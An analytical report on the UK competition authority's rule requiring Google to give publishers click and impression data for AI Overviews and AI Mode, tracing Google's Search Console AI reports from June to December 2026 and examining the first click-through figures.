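The Financial Times and two news trade bodies thought six months was too long. They argued that the evidence of harm was already strong and that Google could build on existing systems. Google expected to introduce the main parts of its new control within six months but asked for nine months for page-level controls, which needed more engineering work. The CMA allowed six months for the main parts and nine for the page-level controls.

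Google's reports will be the main routine check on the data. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to list every metric it gives publishers and state the level of aggregation. Google must also give reasons for any changes and explain how the metrics help publishers make informed decisions. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version of these reports.

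Several publishers and trade bodies wanted an independent audit at the outset, followed by continued outside scrutiny. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA decided not to require the initial audit because Google would have to submit a plan and regular reports, but it can still commission an outside report if it has concerns. Only Google has the full records, so a publisher that doubts its click count depends on the CMA choosing to investigate.

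### The dispute over separate figures for each feature

Publishers most often asked for separate data on AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA lists 16 responses that raised this, including those from the BBC, the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and the travel companies Skyscanner and Trainline. Some argued that people use the two features differently and that the features send different amounts of traffic. With separate figures, a publisher could adapt its content and commercial strategy to each feature.

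The News Media Association wanted Google to report on AI features in the same detail as on ordinary search, and in real time. It also wanted to know what kinds of question led Google to use a publisher's content, how often advertising appeared beside the answer, and whether the user was a person or an AI agent. Other respondents wanted data on how often Google crawled their pages and for what purpose, which they said would help them negotiate with Google and monitor their intellectual property rights. The Affiliate and Partner Marketing Association asked for Search Console to show AI impressions, citations in AI results and clicks from AI features, most of which the final rule covers.

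Google at first objected that its AI features would change over time, so separate figures for each would not be "future proof", and that it had not historically given engagement data for individual features of ordinary search. It later added that people move between AI Overviews and AI Mode while keeping the context of their question, so the two increasingly work as one product. Google argued that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time, while a combined figure would show publishers the longer trend. The CMA removed the specific cause of this volatility from the published decision, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the volatility is.

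In January the CMA provisionally sided with Google. It said it was not clear that publishers could act on separate figures, and that a rule naming particular features might work less well as those features changed. It asked for more evidence. In June the CMA said it had not seen a convincing case for more granular metrics and left the level of detail unchanged. It thought combined figures would be enough for publishers to use the controls effectively.

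That reasoning depends on the CMA's decision not to require separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It declined because they could be more onerous and make the controls too complicated. A publisher that can only leave both features or stay in both has less need to know which one sends more visitors.

The CMA also narrowed the stated purpose of the data. In the January draft of the notes, the figures were meant to inform decisions about consent and about how Google uses and surfaces a publisher's content. In the final notes, they are meant to inform only the decision about whether to use the controls. The CMA still expects publishers to learn what drives their traffic, but it no longer requires the data to achieve this. Combined figures are easier to defend under the narrower purpose, and most of the publishers' arguments for separate figures concerned the purpose the CMA dropped.

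Those arguments had some force, because a combined rate can mislead. Suppose a site has these figures in two successive months:

| | Month 1: impressions | Month 1: clicks | Month 1: CTR | Month 2: impressions | Month 2: clicks | Month 2: CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| AI Mode | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% | 4,000 | 200 | 5.0% |
| Combined | 12,000 | 200 | 1.7% | 14,000 | 300 | 2.1% |

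The click rate stayed the same in each feature, but the site appeared more often in AI Mode. The owner sees only the bottom row and might wrongly conclude that a change to the site had made people more likely to click.

Google's point about volatility is valid in some cases. If Google starts to answer a question in AI Mode that it used to answer in an AI Overview, the separate counts may change sharply while the combined count barely changes. But that is a reason to publish the combined count alongside the separate ones, and publishers could then ignore whichever was less useful to them. The rule doesn't prevent Google from publishing both, and in January the CMA described combined clicks, impressions and CTR as a minimum.

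### The dispute over click quality

Publishers did better on click quality. Google argued that most of them could already assess it by combining Search Console with their own analytics, and that a duty to produce new quality metrics would force it to disclose its methods while its competitors kept theirs private.

The CMA rejected Google's first argument. It found the existing information insufficient and said publishers needed data on click quality to make an effective choice, since they cannot value AI traffic from the number of visits alone. But it agreed that Google should not have to design a quality score. The January draft had left open whether Google would supply such a metric or identify the visits so that publishers could calculate their own. In its final decision, the CMA chose the second option because it thought publishers would trust their own measurements more than Google's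 and the work would be less burdensome for Google. This option also lets publishers measure what matters to them, which may be subscriptions for a newspaper or bookings for a travel site.

Some publishers had also asked for referral labels that distinguished AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover, data on how deeply visitors engaged, and a way to tell human visitors from machines. The CMA required Google only to distinguish AI features from the rest of Google Search.

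### The other duties

The rule also requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from the training of its AI models and from "grounding", the use of retrieved pages to write and check an answer. For AI features in search, publishers must be able to apply the grounding control to whole directories of a site and to single pages. Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, give users a clear way to reach them, and publish explanations of how it uses content and how the controls work. It may not penalise publishers for using the controls, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary results.

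### Supporters and critics

SCiDA, an academic project on digital regulation, broadly supported all four draft requirements but asked for clarifications. In the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google's web search dominance could address a "fundamental asymmetry"*, researcher Dr Ganesh called the proposals "an important first step" but said their effect would depend critically on the design of the opt-out and on the metrics. The PPA, which represents magazine publishers, similarly called transparency "a prerequisite for control".

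In a public response in March, Google (2026) said that it supported the aim of publisher choice and was developing a way for sites to opt out of AI features in Search, but it did not mention click data. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, was more hostile and warned that Google might have to run duplicate or conflicting compliance systems if the government later chose a different opt-out for copyright. The CMA answered that its rule is separate from copyright policy and that it would review the rule if inconsistencies emerged. The trade body's criticism is mainly about the controls and gives little reason to withhold click figures.

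KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, argued that the package as a whole would not lower barriers to entry in search enough, and so would leave the causes of Google's market power in place. It also wanted clearer definitions in the publisher rule. KGI is probably right that click data won't help a rival search engine start. The CMA had a narrower aim for this rule, which was to let publishers make informed decisions about how they deal with Google, and it accepted in January that the rule would not solve all of publishers' problems.

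Payment is the largest remaining problem. The News Media Alliance, a trade group that supported the intent of the rules, saw "material gaps" in them. It cited data showing that the click-through rate from AI applications to sites without AI licensing deals fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% by the end of the year. The data covers AI applications in general, so it is weak evidence about Google Search in particular, but it helps explain why publishers wanted payment as well as measurement. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? urged the CMA to speed up work on fair terms. The CMA replied that the rule should improve publishers' bargaining position, and that it would bring forward further measures if necessary.

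The CMA plans to use impressions, clicks and referral data to judge whether the rule helps publishers keep their traffic. It will also watch for payment deals between publishers and Google. To estimate displaced clicks, it would need experiments like the one whose result it kept confidential.

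## June to November 2026: a report that showed impressions only

On 3 June 2026, the day the CMA imposed its rule, Google launched the generative AI report in Search Console. The report gave site owners separate figures for AI features for the first time, but it showed only impressions. Google added clicks almost six months later.

### What the report showed

The version for Search gave a single count of how often links to a site appeared in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The site's owner could break the count down by page, country, device or date, but could not separate AI Overviews from AI Mode. The version for Discover had no breakdown by device.

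Carolyn Shelby, a search consultant, listed the gaps in Search Engine Journal's *Google Now Reports AI Search Impressions. Here’s How To Read Them*. Besides clicks and CTR, the report lacked search terms, average position, the place of a link within the answer and the passage that Google had drawn on. Glenn Gabe's reaction on LinkedIn, quoted by Search Engine Journal, was "AI reporting coming to GSC! Awesome! No click data. NOT Awesome." (GSC is Search Console.)

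In its launch post, Google said it was asking website owners which data would help them and might add metrics over time. A companion post, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, said Google would introduce additional metrics. Neither post mentioned clicks or gave a date. The CMA's rule required click data for UK searches by 3 December, but Search Engine Journal considered it an open question whether Google would add the data before then.

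On the same day, Google began testing the opt-out control, a Search Console setting that keeps a site's content out of its AI search features. A site that opts out gets no impressions or visits from those features. Google said it would not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. Publishers could not tell how many visits they would lose by opting out. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* described Google as "drip-feeding the data they'd need to assess the impact".

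### When every site got access

Google first gave the report and the control to a subset of website owners in the UK. It expanded access over the summer, and by July the control was appearing in accounts outside the UK.

On 11 August Search Engine Roundtable said the report seemed to be live for everyone, because it was in all of the roughly 25 Search Console profiles its writer checked. John Mueller of Google replied on Reddit that it was "not yet every domain", and Search Engine Roundtable corrected its article, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026). Mueller added that Search Console shows the report only when a site has enough data. A site owner without the report therefore couldn't tell whether Google had not yet released it to the site or the site had too few AI impressions.

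Google released the report worldwide on 31 August 2026, although some sources say September. Google added a note to its launch post saying that it had rolled the report out to all websites worldwide "as of August 31, 2026", and Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* quotes the note. The control went global on the same date. The September date probably comes from the news coverage, since Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) appeared on the morning of 1 September, and Barry Schwartz later wrote that the release took place "in September". Google's help pages added to the confusion because they still described the rollout as unfinished for a while afterwards.

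### What an owner could work out from impressions

An owner could see which pages Google linked to in AI answers, in which countries, and whether the number was rising.

Shelby made the best case for using the data. She called the report "a new diagnostic lens, not a new scoreboard" and valued it for comparing pages. A page that ranks well but rarely appears in AI answers may bury its main point or hide it in a tab or a video. A page with modest rankings and many AI impressions may contain a definition or statistic that Google can easily use, and she would study those pages first. If a handful of pages get most of a site's AI impressions, the owner can check whether they share a template, topic or author. Owners could also check whether AI impressions rose after a substantial revision, though Shelby warned that demand, competing pages and Google's systems may change at the same time.

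These comparisons are a reasonable start, but the missing search terms weaken them. Google shows AI answers far more often for some kinds of search than for others. A page that explains how to treat a lawn may collect more AI impressions than a page that sells weedkiller simply because people ask questions that lead to the first. The owner might then rewrite the sales page for no good reason. Shelby acknowledges that not every search triggers an AI answer, but without the search terms an owner had no good way to correct for this.

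Site owners cannot work out the impressions of ordinary links by subtracting AI impressions from the Performance report's totals, even though those totals include the AI figures. Mueller confirmed in January 2026 that a page linked both in an AI Overview and in the ordinary results below it gets only one impression, according to PPC Land (2026). If a page appears in both places in 1,000 searches, and each searcher brings the overview's link into view, both reports show 1,000 impressions. Subtraction then gives zero for the ordinary link, although it was on the page in every search.

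Owners could still calculate an upper limit on their AI clicks, because a page cannot have had more AI clicks than total clicks. A page with 5,000 AI impressions and 40 total clicks had an AI click-through rate of at most 0.8%. With the same impressions and 2,000 total clicks, the limit was 40%, which is too high to be useful. The method therefore worked only for pages with many AI impressions and very few total clicks, and it could show that AI links performed badly but not that they performed well.

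Comparing total impressions over long periods was also risky. PPC Land had reported in April that a bug had inflated Search Console's impression counts for nearly a year, beginning in May 2025.

### The charge that the data misled marketers

Dan Taylor, who works at a search marketing agency, criticized the report at the end of July in Search Engine Journal's *Google's 'Generative AI' Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketers*. He mainly argued that people often read an AI answer and leave, and that an impression without a click has no economic value to a business. A marketing team that celebrates rising AI impressions may therefore miss a collapse in visits and sales.

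A site's AI impressions can easily rise while its total clicks fall. If Google starts showing overviews for more of the searches where a site appears, the site's AI impressions might double from 10,000 to 20,000 while its total clicks fall from 500 to 400. The AI report would show only the increase. The Performance report would still show the fall, so only teams that look at the AI report alone would miss it. Taylor was worried about large companies that plan budgets around these figures, and a manager who sees a single chart labelled "AI" may well rely on it alone.

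Taylor goes too far in saying that an impression without a click is worth nothing. *Google Has Announced They Will be Adding GenerativeAI Performance Reports to Search* argues that someone may notice a brand or product in an AI answer without clicking, and that this has value even though ordinary analytics can hardly measure it. That is plausible for a company that sells shoes. But a news site funded by advertising earns nothing until the reader visits, so Taylor's claim is nearly right for publishers.

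Taylor also complained that all the links in an AI Overview share its position. He said that if a page was linked in an overview at the top of the results and also ranked fourth below it, Search Console would record an average position of 2.5. Google uses only the highest position in each search, so the figure is actually 1 and the distortion is worse than he thought. But he was wrong to suggest that a link in a closed menu gets the top position, because Google does not count the link until the user opens the menu.

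The distortion existed before the AI report, which doesn't show position. If anything, the report helped, because a site owner whose average position suddenly improved could now check whether AI impressions had risen at the same time.

Taylor and Shelby both wanted companies to judge their success by visits and sales, though their headlines suggest less agreement. Shelby also asked site owners not to calculate a click-through rate (CTR) from AI and ordinary impressions together, but the CTR in the Performance report already combined them.

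### "Billions of clicks"

In July, while site owners could see only impressions, Google gave a figure for AI clicks for the first time. Nick Fox, by then its senior vice president for knowledge and information, wrote on LinkedIn that Google was sending "billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features in Search alone". He gave this figure alongside an older claim that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks to the web every day.

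Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* found no earlier figure from Google for clicks from AI features. It noted that Fox gave no baseline or method and that Google had published no data behind the weekly number. Site owners could not check the number against their own records because Search Console did not separate AI clicks. Even perfect records would have covered only one of the many sites Fox was describing.

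The two numbers are too vague to show what share of Google's traffic comes from AI features. If "billions" means anything from 2 to 10 billion in both cases, Search sends 14 to 70 billion clicks a week and AI features send 2 to 10 billion. The AI features' share of the total could then be anywhere from 3% to 71%.

Fox's claim is still quite believable. Google said in June that more than 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month. Two billion clicks a week would average about three and a half per user per month, which is not many. The number also excludes displaced clicks, so it is compatible with the net loss that Agarwal and Sen measured. Pixel Envy's *Google Says It Still Sends ‘Billions of Clicks’ to Websites* added that Google has many other features that answer questions on the results page, which makes the effect of AI harder to isolate.

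### November 2026

On 2 November, a month before the UK deadline, Google said it had nothing to announce about adding more AI search data to Search Console (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). It did not rule out adding the data. The data arrived 29 days later, so Google had probably done much of the work before it made the statement.

Some site owners looked for other ways to estimate their clicks from AI features. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026), published on 9 November, described a site that had opted out of the features to estimate how many clicks it had been getting from them. The site may also have gained clicks on its ordinary links after opting out, which would make the fall in total clicks smaller than the number of AI clicks lost. The estimate therefore depends on how well one can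 separate the two effects. It also covers only one site, and few publishers would risk a fifth of their search traffic to make their own estimate.

Most publishers were waiting for click data before they tested the opt-out. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, quoted Chris Dicker on 10 November as saying that "everyone is holding off". Dicker runs Candr Media, which owns the review site Trusted Reviews. He expected the data shortly before Black Friday, the late-November sales day, when publishers would not want to experiment with their visibility on Google. The data came four days after Black Friday. The Economist Group had not tested the opt-out either, and Google still had not confirmed that publishers outside the UK would get click data.

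The first report that clicks were coming did not come from Google. On Sunday 29 November, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative Al Features Report*, wrote that Google would add them within weeks. His article mixed a tip with his own guesses, and he labelled them clearly:

| What the article contained | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Google will add clicks to the AI reports | An anonymous source |
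| The change will come "in the coming weeks" | The same source |
| It may come sooner, because Google usually stops releasing changes before the year-end holidays | Schwartz's reasoning |
| Google will start with a limited group, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement | Schwartz's guess |
| A picture of the report with click figures | A mock-up that Schwartz made himself |

The picture could easily mislead anyone who saw it without the article, as a fake screenshot had in September 2025, although this time the author said it was not real.

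A day later, *Search Console pourrait bientôt afficher les clics des IA* (2026), from the French trade site Position Zéro, relayed the report carefully. It said that the tip came from an anonymous source and covered clicks but gave no indication about search terms. It also said that the 3 December deadline applied to the UK and did not set a date for the rest of the world.

Google confirmed the click data change on 1 December, and Schwartz began his summary that morning with "I told you it was coming". Accounts that date the announcement to November are wrong, because Google announced nothing about click data that month. On 30 November, its public position was still that it would add metrics over time, without saying which.

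## December 2026: what Google added and what is still missing

On 1 December 2026, Google announced that it was adding clicks and click-through rates (CTR), query groups, and AI impression share to its figures on AI features. Query groups report similar searches under one topic. Clicks and CTR began to appear in Search Console that day. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described query groups and AI impression share as still "coming".

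Google published Loew's announcement on the company blog and *Deeper insights into your Search generative AI and property group performance* (2026) on its blog for site owners. It probably briefed the trade press beforehand, since Southern and Schwartz published their articles within a minute of Loew's post. Southern's use of "coming" may therefore reflect what Google told reporters.

Kunz, however, told German readers in *Google Search Console* on the same day that all three additions were available immediately. Five days later, in *Search Console AI Clicks*, Sanchez (2026) examined the sites his marketing agency manages. He also described query groups and impression share in the present tense, but his screenshot of a client's report shows clicks, impressions and CTR. Most likely Google released clicks first and the other two additions had reached few sites, if any, by then.

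| Addition | What it shows | Where | State in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and CTR | Visits from AI features, and clicks divided by impressions | Both generative AI reports | Live |
| Query groups | Topics people asked about when a site appeared in an AI answer | A new AI card in the Insights report | Announced, with conflicting accounts of whether they were live |
| AI impression share | A percentage band for each query group | With the query groups | As for query groups |

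The release also covers accounts on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, which owners can register in Search Console. According to Kunz, a company can now see how these accounts perform in AI search and combine them with its website in a "property group". The group's dashboard shows their combined clicks and impressions. If Google adds the figures without removing duplicates, an AI answer that links to both a company's site and its YouTube channel counts as two impressions for the group.

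### Clicks in both reports

Google announced the change to its Search and Discover reports in a post that Sanchez quotes: "Starting today, we are adding clicks and average CTR to both reports." Loew wrote that sites "globally" could see the new figures for Search. A site still needs enough AI impressions before Google shows it the report, as Search Engine Roundtable noted in August, so a very small site may get AI clicks but be unable to see them.

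"Average CTR" means total clicks divided by total impressions, not the average of the pages' rates. If one page has 10 clicks from 100 impressions (10%) and another has 9 clicks from 900 (1%), their average CTR is 19 clicks divided by 1,000 impressions, or 1.9%. The average of the two rates is 5.5%.

An owner who downloads the table and averages the CTR column gets the second number. Google also replaces values unavailable in the report with zeros in the downloaded file, which can distort the average in the other direction. Dividing total clicks by total impressions is safer.

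According to Google, the table in the Discover report lists the page that supplied the information under its canonical address (the main one, if the same page exists at several). The reader may land on a different address, so the site's own analytics may show the visit under another page. Google can also leave days with very little data out of the chart but include them in the total, so the daily values may add up to less than the total.

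### How far back the clicks go

The click data Google released on 1 December included clicks from before that date. When Sanchez collected his data on 6 December, the report had clicks from 5 September to 4 December. On the day of the release, Wilson-Beales was already able to compare click-through rates between two periods. Google must have been recording these clicks for some time before it released them.

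Sanchez's dates span 91 days, which matches the three months that Search Console shows by default. His starting date may therefore just reflect that setting, and older clicks may well be available. With only the dates he gives, a shop owner could compare November with October, but not this year's Black Friday with last year's.

Even a comparison within those three months needs some care, because Google moved inline links higher up in AI answers in October.

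### How Google forms query groups

In October 2025, Google introduced query groups for search data as a whole in the Insights report, a simplified summary inside Search Console. An AI system groups similar queries, and the groups may change over time, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Query Groups Report Comes To Google Search Console Insights* (2025). In Google's example, from its own site for website owners, clicks from searches about search engine optimization had fallen by 9%, while clicks from searches about Core Web Vitals, Google's measures of how quickly and smoothly a page loads, had risen by 228%. Both trends would have been hard to spot in a long list of individual queries.

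Google's help page for that summary, *Insights report*, explains how the original groups work. Google names each group after its best-performing query and shows the group's total clicks and a few example queries. It also lists the groups that gained or lost the most clicks, ranked by number rather than percentage, so a group that grows from 1,000 to 1,100 clicks ranks above one that grows from 10 to 60. Sites with few queries get an ordinary list instead of groups.

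The December release adds a card for AI features to the Insights report. According to Kunz, the card groups questions by meaning and shows the top, rising and falling groups. Schwartz wrote that the new data was coming to both generative AI reports, but query groups can hardly apply to Discover, because users don't enter searches there.

An owner can click on one of the original groups to see its queries, but Google does not allow this for AI features. It says that so many queries in AI features are "one-of-a-kind" that it cannot show them individually and still protect people's privacy.

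The privacy concern is reasonable because people ask AI search longer questions, which may mention an illness, an employer or a small village. If a page received only one AI click in a day and Google showed the question behind it, the owner could find the visit in the site's logs and connect the question to a particular visitor. Showing fifty questions about the same illness as a group makes that much harder.

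But that reason doesn't justify withholding questions that many people ask. Google could list the common ones and group the rest. Some AI queries already appear, unlabeled, in the ordinary Performance report. For GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, Jan-Willem Bobbink searched the queries of 155 sites for phrases that make sense only as part of a conversation, such as "yes please" and "what about salary". He found them on 88 of the 118 sites with data for the final week, in September 2026.

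Bobbink also found that replies to an AI grew 21-fold and follow-up questions 39-fold over 16 months. These multiples are less dramatic than they sound because his data began in June 2025, the month Google added AI Mode to Search Console. But the examples show that Google does not consider every AI query too private to display.

Withholding the queries also makes the groups harder to trust. If clicks for "lawn weeds" double, people may be more interested in weeds, or Google's system may have moved some queries there from "lawn care". A site owner could check this in the original groups by looking at their queries. With the AI groups, the best available check is whether a neighbouring group shrank at the same time.

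### What AI impression share may mean

Google reports each query group's AI impression share in bands of 20 percentage points, starting at 0–20%. Kunz's German sentence describing the measure is ambiguous, and its two readings can give very different numbers.

For example, Google might show 10,000 AI answers to questions in the query group "lawn weeds", with 1,500 of them linking to a particular gardening site. Across all topics, 3,000 AI answers might link to that site.

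| Possible meaning | Calculation | Result | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI answers on the topic that link to the site | 1,500 / 10,000 | 15% | 0–20% |
| Share of the site's appearances in AI answers that come from the topic | 1,500 / 3,000 | 50% | 40–60% |

If the first meaning is correct, the site is missing from most AI answers about lawn weeds and might benefit from better pages on the subject. If the second is correct, lawn weeds are its strongest topic.

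Google probably intends the first meaning, although Kunz's sentence, taken literally, fits the second slightly better. Google's advertising service already uses "impression share" for the impressions an advertiser received as a proportion of those it could have received. The bands also make more sense under the first meaning. Under the second, if each query belongs to one group, the groups' shares could total no more than 100%, so a site with twenty topics of similar size would see the lowest band for all of them. An owner should check the definition in Google's help pages before acting on the figure.

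If the first meaning is right, impression share can help explain a rise in AI impressions, which click and impression counts alone cannot do. Impressions can rise because Google links to a site more often or because it shows more AI answers on the subject. In the second case, the site's share stays the same.

The wide bands limit this use. A site could go from 21% to 39% with no visible change, then move up a band by gaining two more points. The bands also make it hard to estimate how many AI answers Google shows on a topic. If an owner knew that 1,000 answers linked to the site and the band was 20–40%, the total could be anything from 2,500 to 5,000.

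### What site owners still cannot see

The Search report still combines AI Overviews and AI Mode. Practical Ecommerce complained in June that the report had no filter to show which feature had produced an impression, and it now has none for clicks either. If Google changes how links look in AI Overviews and a site's AI clicks fall, the owner cannot tell whether they fell in AI Overviews or in AI Mode. Bobbink's method of spotting conversations by their wording doesn't help, because it needs the individual queries.

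The missing queries also make it hard to interpret a site's click-through rate. People who search for a company by name usually want its website and are likely to click, while people with a general question may be satisfied by the answer. The following figures are invented:

| Type of search | AI impressions | AI clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the company by name | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
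| General questions | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Total in the report | 10,000 | 290 | 2.9% |

The total of 2.9% describes neither group of people. Query groups may separate the two if Google puts searches for the company's name in their own group and shows clicks and impressions for each group. An owner still won't be able to compare the AI link with the ordinary link for the same search, which would be the most informative comparison.

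For news publishers, the most awkward gap concerns Top Stories, the box of headlines that Google shows for topics in the news. This box can appear inside an AI Overview, and Wilson-Beales points out that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI report counts these headlines. A headline there works much like a headline anywhere else in Search, whereas a source link in the text supports an answer the reader has already seen. If the report does count the headlines, a newspaper may have a good AI click-through rate mainly because people click on them.

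John Mueller of Google said that Google counts an impression when either AI feature shows a link to the site, TechWyse reported. This suggests that a Top Stories headline inside an overview counts, since it is such a link. But Mueller was answering a question about icons, combined cards and links that users have to open, so he may not have had Top Stories in mind. The help page doesn't explain how Google treats cards and clusters, according to Search Engine Journal.

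The possible error is large enough to matter. Wilson-Beales cites data from the analytics firm NewzDash on UK results for trending news topics. Of the results with a Top Stories box, a sizeable minority had it inside the AI Overview. He suggests that publishers search for the topics of ten stories with high AI click-through rates while the stories are live, and save screenshots of where their links appear. This won't separate the clicks, but it will show a publisher whether the problem affects its own stories.

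Wilson-Beales notes that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the main Discover figures include those from AI features. In its June launch post, Google mentioned Search and Discover together and then said that the data was part of "the overall performance report", but Discover has its own performance report. Until Google clarifies this, a publisher cannot safely calculate what share of its Discover clicks comes from AI features.

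The AI figures are not available through the Search Console API, the connection that other software uses to collect data. Google had announced new filtering and reporting features for its Search Analytics API in November, but Wilson-Beales found on 1 December that the API still lacked AI impressions and clicks. Site owners have to read the figures in Search Console or export them by hand. This is manageable for one site, but an agency that wants both reports every week for 50 client sites has to make 100 exports a week.

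The table also shows at most 1,000 rows, which is a problem for large sites. A newspaper with 50,000 articles can filter the report by section to see more of them, but it cannot have software collect everything overnight. Independent researchers who want to compare hundreds of sites have to persuade each owner to export the data.

Google may want to settle the format first. When site owners asked for the original query groups in the API in October 2025, Mueller replied that it was "a bit soon" and that he preferred to add data once Google was sure the data would last. He was not talking about AI clicks, but the same reasoning could apply to a report that has already changed once in six months.

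### Microsoft's report for Bing

Microsoft has reported AI citations in Bing Webmaster Tools, its equivalent of Search Console, since February 2026, four months before Google launched its first AI report. A citation means that an AI answer refers to a page as a source, so it is closer to a Google impression than to a click. Citations and impressions are not directly comparable, because Google leaves out links that the user never brought into view, while Bing may count a citation either way. A site owner can use both to see which pages each company's AI draws on, but citation counts don't measure visits to the site.

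### The release compared with the UK duties

The CMA set out the data it expects in notes on its rule for publishers. Google's release meets most of these expectations:

| What the CMA expects | What Google provides | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Data on when an AI feature displays a publisher's content | Impressions, counted when a link is in view | Partly |
| Click-throughs from AI features | Clicks in both generative AI reports | Yes |
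| Click-through rate | Clicks divided by impressions | Yes |
| Figures separate from ordinary results | Separate reports for AI features | Yes |
| A widely accessible platform | Search Console | Yes, for sites with enough AI impressions |
| An easy way to identify visits from AI features | Nothing among the additions of 1 December | Apparently not |

The rule allows Google to combine data for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so the lack of separate figures is not a breach. It also does not require Google to provide individual queries or API access. Query groups and impression share go beyond what the CMA asks for in its notes.

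Google's impression data only partly matches what the CMA described, because Google counts links and the CMA wrote about content. An AI Overview can use a publisher's reporting while the link to the publisher stays behind a button that the reader never presses. Google then records no impression, even though it has arguably displayed the publisher's content. The CMA may accept link counts as a practical measure, since it is hard to tell which page each sentence in an AI answer comes from.

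The threshold for seeing the report could also be a problem, because the CMA wants publishers to have their own figures and a small British site below the threshold gets none. Google could argue that data on a handful of impressions would be of little use to the owner and might reveal too much about individual users.

The most serious omission is referral information, which would let publishers identify visits from AI features in their own analytics. Search Console gives totals, so a publisher can see that it received 290 AI clicks but not which visits they were. Kunz's list of the changes includes no label or other signal that would identify those visits.

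That does not prove a breach, because the CMA lets Google depart from the notes if it still complies with the rule. Google could also have introduced referral information separately by 3 December. Its first compliance report, due on 3 January 2027, should show how it intends to meet this expectation.

### A worldwide release and a British deadline

The UK rule covers only AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK. In *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, Dobler (2026) told German site owners on 30 November about the coming British figures and advised them to check how much of their traffic came from the UK. The next day, Google began releasing click data for users everywhere.

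Google had treated its opt-out control the same way. In June, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that the CMA had required the control for the UK and that Google planned to offer it worldwide.

Releasing the click report worldwide instead of only in Britain was a smaller step than it looks, because publishers in every country were already entitled to figures on their UK clicks. Google therefore had to build the report for sites around the world. It could have limited the figures to British users, but site owners would then have seen clicks for one country and impressions for all the others, which would have confused them and led to complaints.

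Neither Google nor the CMA appears to have said publicly that the rule led to the release. Google presented the new data as a way for websites to "optimize for all the ways people are searching". The case for a connection rests mostly on timing. Google launched its first AI report on the day the CMA imposed the rule. It added click data two days before the rule took effect, about two and a half years after launching AI Overviews without it.

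The date has other possible explanations. Google had said in June that it would add metrics over time, and Schwartz had noted that Google usually stops releasing changes before the year-end holidays, so early December is a natural time to finish a project. The rule also does not explain query groups and impression share, which the CMA did not ask for. The deadline probably influenced when Google released clicks and CTR, but the timing alone does not show that Google would have withheld them without the deadline.

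## The first click-through rates from site owners

Google released the click data on 1 December 2026 with its own summary. According to Loew, among sites that get daily impressions in Google's AI features for Search, "50% see a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall". Within hours, site owners and marketing consultants began publishing their own figures. Some had far lower click-through rates (CTRs) in AI features and others had higher ones, partly because their sites differ and partly because they added up the numbers differently.

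### Google's claim about half of sites

Google's figure counts sites, so a newspaper with a million AI impressions a day and a plumber with five each count once. If half of all sites do better in AI features than elsewhere in Search and the other half do the same or worse, the typical site does about equally well in both. The figure doesn't show how large the differences are, or whether the sites that do better get most of the traffic.

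The sentence also doesn't define "daily impressions". If one impression a day is enough, the result for many sites depends on chance. Suppose a site gets one AI impression a day for 90 days, and people click its links 1% of the time wherever they appear. It has a 40% chance (0.99 to the power of 90) of getting no AI clicks, for an AI CTR of 0%. A single click would raise that to 1.1%, just above its overall rate. About 60% of such sites would therefore seem to do better in AI features, even though people are just as likely to click their links elsewhere.

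Sanchez also quotes a second figure from Google, that nearly a third of clicks from AI features in Search go to a site the user has not visited from Search in the past year. Judging this figure would require the same one for ordinary links. If a similar share of clicks on ordinary links go to unfamiliar sites, AI features are no better at introducing people to new ones.

### Ten sites with 165 million impressions

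The most quotable CTR from outside Google, 0.15%, comes from Schwartz (2026), *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*. He collected AI figures for about ten sites, which together had 165 million impressions and about 250,000 clicks. He writes "over 10" sites in one place and "ten" in another, and doesn't say which dates the figures cover.

The 0.15% is a pooled CTR, meaning all the clicks divided by all the impressions, so large sites weigh most. Here one site dominates, with 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. Those shares are enough to work out its rate and that of the others:

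| | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 153.1 million | 171,000 | 0.11% |
| All the others | 11.9 million | 79,000 | 0.66% |
| Total | 165 million | 250,000 | 0.15% |

Leaving out a single site makes the pooled CTR more than four times as high.

The individual sites' rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. Five of the ten were below 1%, and the second and third highest were 4.23% and 3.58%. Schwartz doesn't list the rest, but these figures put the simple average of the ten rates between 1.5% and 2.3%, at least ten times the pooled rate. The three sites with the highest rates must be small. If they had more than about 2.2 million impressions between them, they would have had more clicks than all the smaller sites combined.

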